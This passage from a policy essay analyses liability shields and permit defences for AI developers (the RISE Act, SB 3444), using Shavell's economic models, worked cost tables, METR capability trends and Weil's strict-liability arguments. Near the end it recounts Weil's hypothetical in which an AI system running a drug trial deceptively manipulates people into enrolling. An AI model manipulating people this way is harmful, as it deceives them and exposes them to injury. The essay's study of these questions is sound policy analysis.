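The RISE Act is also easier to defend because a person remains responsible. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) stresses that the act does not give blanket immunity and that professionals remain responsible for their advice. Britain's self-driving law instead protects the person in the driving seat and gives general responsibility to the company. A doctor is better placed than a passenger to catch a mistake, but a doctor who checks hundreds of correct answers may still miss a wrong one, as Rafaela Vasquez missed a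 pedestrian.

*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists the bill's introduction as the only action and shows no cosponsors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if Congress passed it, both the doctor and the developer could still face criminal charges over a patient's death, because the immunity is expressly civil.

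## How a permit defence changes what a developer does

SB 3444 and the RISE Act would have protected developers that followed certain rules. Protection like this gives a developer a good reason to follow the rules, but it removes one reason to go beyond them. How much this matters depends mostly on how good the rules are and how fast they go out of date.

### Why economists recommend both rules and liability

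Until the 1980s, economists mostly treated safety rules and liability as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell started from the weaknesses of each and showed why a government may want both.

A regulator rarely knows how dangerous each firm is, so in Shavell's model it sets a single standard suited to the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous firms spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each firm knows its own risks and expects to pay for the harm it causes. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and some victims never sue, often because they cannot trace the harm to its source.

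Society does best if a firm spends the amount x on care that minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. The firm instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm owns. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is.

Combining regulation with liability can partly make up for the weaknesses of each. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. If firms also face liability, have $80,000 each in assets and expect to be sued for 90% of accidents, the best standard falls to $70. Liability makes firms that would cause more than about $13,000 of harm spend more than $70, so only the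 others need the standard. But if firms have $60,000 in assets and expect to be sued for only half of accidents, the best standard is $86.12 again and liability adds nothing.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) also compares the administrative costs of liability and regulation. A lawsuit costs money only after an accident, but a regulator has to spend money checking firms that never hurt anyone.

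Shavell's models are about civil damages. A criminal fine affects a company in much the same way, except that the prosecutor usually has to prove fault. Prison affects managers differently, which matters most when the company is poor.

### A worked example

Suppose a disaster caused by an AI model would do $1,000 million of harm. The developer can spend nothing, $10 million or $30 million on precautions. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

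| Spending on precautions | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total expected cost | Total if the risks double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 4% | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 30 | 1% | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Spending 30 on precautions is best for society, but the official standard requires only precautions that cost 10. If compliance gives the developer a complete shield, it pays nothing after a disaster, so it has no financial reason to spend more than 10, and the total expected cost is 50. If the developer has no shield and must pay for all the harm, it spends 30, because that lowers its total expected cost from 50 to 40. The shield therefore raises the total expected cost by 10.

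Suppose users connect the model to new tools and every risk doubles, while the standard stays the same. The shielded developer still spends 10, and the total cost rises to 90. The liable developer spends 30, for a total of 50. The gap between the two totals has grown from 10 to 40, and it would reach 100 if the risks doubled again. The shielded developer's own costs have not changed, so it would not see the problem in its accounts.

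A shield does no such damage when the standard is right. If the regulator had required the precautions that cost 30, the shielded developer would spend 30, and liability would not make it more careful. Logue, in *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort*, asks how tort law, the law of civil compensation, should adjust where an agency already regulates an activity extensively. In this example, it would be safe to reduce tort law's role only if the regulator knew the figures in the table and kept up with changes to them.

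Shavell's advice to set a low standard depends on keeping liability as well. A legislature that expects liability to make firms take further precautions will set a low standard, as in the $70 case. If a later law makes compliance with that standard a complete defence, firms will stop at a level of precaution that the legislature never meant to be sufficient on its own.

### A developer that cannot pay

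Suppose the developer owns only 200. Even without a shield, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is 20 with no precautions, 18 if it spends 10 on them, and 32 if it spends 30. It picks 10, as it would with a shield. In this example, a developer has to own about 667 before liability makes it spend 30. A rich developer also picks 10 once it puts the chance of having to pay below two in three.

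A developer with assets of 100 pays least by taking no precautions, which costs it 10 on average, compared with 14 for the basic precautions. Such a firm spends money on precautions only if the standard requires it. A permit system is therefore most useful where damages are too large for the company to pay, and a regulator that knew the figures could require every developer to take the precautions that cost 30.

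Personal criminal liability also helps here, because a manager can still go to prison even though bankruptcy limits the company's loss to 200. The manager of a developer that owns 200 may therefore insist on better precautions even though they cost the company more than they save it. If a permit also protected managers from prosecution, this developer would have no reason to spend more than the standard required.

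The argument is stronger for deaths and serious injuries, because no payment fully compensates for them. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that relying on negligence suits alone is inefficient in these cases and that combining them with regulation may be best.

There is little direct evidence that firms stop at the minimum when a shield protects them. ICG Hazard, the Kentucky coal company, kept its shield after taking the one selenium sample that its permit required, but five leading AI companies have let federal officials test their models under voluntary agreements. Companies also care about their reputation and may hope to avoid stricter laws. None of the five has a shield from criminal charges, so their behaviour does not show what they would do with one.

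### How far a rule can fall behind

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only 18 months after enactment. At this rate, the length of task that AI models can finish would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. If the best models could finish a task of one working day when Congress wrote a rule, they could finish a task of more than six working weeks by the time the rule applied.

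The factor is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the task lengths were much less certain. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put the factor between 23 and 47. At METR's older long-run estimate of six to seven months, the factor would be only six to eight.

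Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts exaggerate what AI does in real workplaces. Naam found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, according to Naam. If real-world task length is the better guide, a rule falls behind more slowly than METR's figure implies.

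Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why task length is not danger

Being able to do tasks 32 times longer does not make a model 32 times more dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is based mostly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) cautions that results differ enormously between fields, and the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to work visually with a computer screen. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)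 reports that, in the November update, models also did poorly on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful.

Some serious harms don't require a long task. ChatGPT answered Phoenix Ikner's questions in moments, and the main concern in that case is whether it should have answered them. For crimes such as hacking, task length is a better guide to the danger, because a break-in can take a skilled person days of connected work and an attacker who gives up halfway may do little damage. But the danger also depends on the model's access, its safeguards and its users. Better safeguards could keep the risk steady as abilities grow.

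The factor of 32 therefore measures how outdated the regulator's information about the model may be. The risk could have risen by much less, or by more for a particular crime. In the worked example, doubling the risk was enough to make the shield four times as costly.

Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A rule that lists ten hacking tests may be useless after 18 months because every new model passes or fails all of them. A rule that requires a developer to test whatever its newest model can do, and fix what it finds, lasts much longer. However, a developer has more difficulty proving that it complied with the second kind of rule, so a defence based on it gives less certainty.

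### What the developer tells the agency

A permit defence also affects whether the agency learns that its standard is too low. Suppose the developer's own tests show that the risks have doubled, and nobody else knows. If the developer tells the agency, the agency will require the precautions that cost 30, but if it says nothing, it can keep spending 10. The developer in this table is rich enough to pay for a disaster, and each figure is the developer's own expected cost.

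| Legal rule | If it tells the agency | If it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shield | 30 | 10 |
| Shield for disclosed risks only | 30 | 90 |
| Complete shield unless prosecutors prove deceit, which they manage one time in ten | 30 | 18 |
| No shield, full liability | 50 | 50 |

If a permit shields the developer completely, telling the agency about a risk costs the developer 20 and gains it nothing. A shield that covers only disclosed risks, like the one US courts apply to water pollution, reverses this incentive. A developer that stays silent would have to pay for a disaster, so disclosing the risk is much cheaper, even though it leads to a stricter requirement.

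The fraud exception may not deter developers from lying in permit applications. With the risks doubled, honesty is cheaper than lying only if prosecutors can prove the deceit in more than a quarter of cases, and they may not manage that because this kind of fraud is hard to prove. Prison sentences for the people who lied would add a deterrent that the table leaves out.

A developer can also avoid the fraud exception by never running the test. It has a financial reason to do this, because if it tests and finds the problem, it must either spend 30 or commit fraud, whereas if it doesn't test, it can spend 10 without committing fraud. The Fourth Circuit dealt with this in the A & G Coal case by requiring applicants to find out whether selenium was present. An AI law could similarly list the dangers that every applicant must test for, but the list would leave out any danger that nobody had thought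 of.

### How liability can discourage testing

Removing the permit defence does not solve this problem. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because society relies heavily on the same developers to discover those risks.

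The worked example shows how this can happen when liability depends on fault. Suppose the risks have doubled and a jury would find an ignorant developer negligent in one case in five. A developer that spends 10 and never tests has an expected cost of 26. If it tests, learns of the danger and takes the better precautions, it spends 30. It therefore saves 4 by not testing, but the public faces an 8 per cent chance of disaster instead of 2 per cent.

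The incentive is probably stronger in criminal law, because a test report showing that managers knew of a risk can turn an accident into a crime. A manager who never saw such a report can be charged with negligence at most, and negligence is not enough for some crimes. A prosecutor would first ask for the same records that companies need for good safety work.

Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves like a human criminal, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, victims should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Developers would then gain less from staying ignorant, because victims could sue without internal documents. The proposal would be hard to apply in criminal law, where the prosecution has to prove fault beyond reasonable doubt. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules would be enough, and calls for government bodies or neutral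 outside experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

That is an argument for regulation before release, but not necessarily for letting the resulting permit block liability. The best case for linking the two is that developers will show outsiders more if doing so gives them some protection. A permit defence gives them that incentive if it covers only the risks they disclosed, but not if it covers every risk.

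### The case for a permit defence

Liability can make a developer too cautious. Suppose a developer expects to earn 35 from a model that would also give users benefits worth 100, for which it cannot charge. If it has to pay for every disaster, its lowest expected cost is 40, so it does not release the model. Society avoids costs of 40 but loses benefits of 135. If a permit shields the developer from liability, it spends 10 and releases the model. Society then gets benefits of 135 at a total cost of 50, a net gain of 85.

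Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes account of benefits that go to other people. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, the developer in this example would spend 30, owe nothing after a disaster, and still make a profit of 5. The public would get the same benefits as under the shield, but with better precautions. The rule works this way only if juries can recognise good precautions, and critics of liability doubt that they can.

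If a developer spent 30 and juries still wrongly blamed it in six cases out of ten, its expected cost would be 36 and it would again keep the model off the market. An approval from specialists could prevent such mistakes. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for certain medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that their federal approval blocks many state-law suits by injured patients.

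Unpredictable juries can also make companies less careful. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, the working paper behind a well-known 1990 article, studied a firm that has to guess how much care a court will demand. If the firm is fairly sure of the answer, it tends to take slightly too much care, because a little extra makes liability much less likely. If it is very unsure, it takes too little, because extra care does little to protect it. They gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty.

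If juries decided AI cases by tossing a coin, for instance, a developer facing the original risks would expect to pay 30 in all if it spent 10 on precautions and 35 if it spent 30, so it would choose the weaker precautions. Kolstad and colleagues proposed a minimum standard below the ideal level, which raises the firm's care while leaving it liable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later supplied a mild extra assumption that the argument needed. Kolstad and colleagues also noted that no court at the time accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence. Uncertainty about juries is therefore a better reason to have a standard than to treat compliance as immunity.

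Smaller companies have a fair complaint about cost. A large developer can afford years of litigation, while a small one may go bankrupt even if it wins. A clear list of requirements would let it know in advance what it has to do. But a small developer also has the least to lose from damages, as in the example of the firm with assets of 200, so a permit defence removes one of the few remaining pressures on it. A simple standard, official help with testing, and protection from minor charges for honest mistakes would help small developers while keeping more of that pressure.

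### The case against one

Gabriel Weil, the Touro University professor who criticised SB 3444, would not give compliance that effect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which are already subject to strict liability.

Weil objects to negligence because courts ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the journey was worth the danger. In an AI case, it would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have released a model it did not understand. A permit defence would narrow the question further, since the court would only have to check whether the developer complied with the permit.

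Weil also argues that good practice may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer could use the best available safeguards and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to delay the release. A company might do that if it expects to pay for the harm, but it has no reason to if following the rules means it will not have to pay.

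The most common objection to strict liability is that it would slow down useful work. Weil answers that if the benefits of a model exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. The earlier example casts doubt on this, because the developer earned only 35 of the 135 in benefits. Weil is right if AI companies can charge for most of the value they create, but if most of it goes to people who pay little or nothing, strict liability will keep some good models off the market.

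Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company, and proposes punitive damages for near misses. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the same kind of deceit could have done far more harm, so the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

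In the worked example, charging for near misses could influence the developer that owns 200. Assume there are ten near misses for every disaster, and that better precautions reduce both equally. If courts charged 100 for each near miss, the developer's expected bill would be 100 with no precautions, 40 with the basic ones and 10 with the best. It would face the same expected bills if it could pay for the disaster itself, so it would spend 30 on precautions. But if there were only one near miss per disaster, the charge would have to be 1,000, which the developer could not pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that approval before release may be needed as a backstop if near misses are rare.

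Weil's argument is about financial liability and is much less persuasive when applied to prison sentences. Making a careful company pay for an accident moves the cost to the party that profited from the risk, whereas convicting a manager who did what the experts required punishes someone who may have done nothing wrong. A legal system could make the company pay despite its permit and still let the manager use the permit to contest a charge of recklessness.

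### Keeping the defence up to date

The simplest remedy for an outdated standard is a permit that expires. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. Over the five years of a Clean Water Act permit, it would double more than sixteen times. Nobody should take that projection literally, but it shows why the length of an AI permit should not be based on that of a factory permit. The permit should expire even if the developer has not changed the model, since users find new ways around safeguards and connect old models to new tools.

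An agency with few staff may renew short permits without a new review, and a developer could then defend itself with a recent approval based on old tests. The government may also extend the deadline under pressure, as Italy did for the Taranto steelworks. An automatic expiry date helps only if the defence ends on that date.

A duty to report new risks works faster than waiting for the permit's renewal. The expected fine has to exceed what the developer saves by keeping quiet. In the example it saves 20, so if the authorities discover one hidden risk in ten, the fine must be more than 200. That would bankrupt the small developer, which could pay no more than it owns. This is another reason to make individuals responsible, as Britain does by requiring self-driving companies to name a person who is responsible for their safety information.

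A third remedy would end the defence once the developer knows that the standard is inadequate. If the risks in the example double and the developer knows it, continuing to spend 10 would give it an expected cost of 90. Switching to the better precautions would cost it 50, even if it remained liable for any disaster, so it would switch. The Miteni judgment is similar, since the lack of an official limit did not protect executives whose company had measured the pollution.

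This rule again penalises developers for knowing about dangers. The Clean Water Act avoids this by making managers' beliefs irrelevant. A legislature could instead reduce the problem by requiring regular tests and ending the defence only when the developer has specific evidence of a danger the agency did not consider, such as a failed test or repeated user reports.

A permit defence could also reward a developer for reporting evidence of a danger. Suppose the law gave the developer 30 days to report the evidence and kept its protection in place while the agency decided what to do. The developer would then have a reason to test and a reason to report. Neither complete protection nor liability without a permit defence gives it both. But if the agency received the report and did nothing, the developer would stay protected while the danger continued. The law would therefore need to set the agency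 a deadline too, after which the protection for that risk would end unless the agency had accepted the risk in a published decision.
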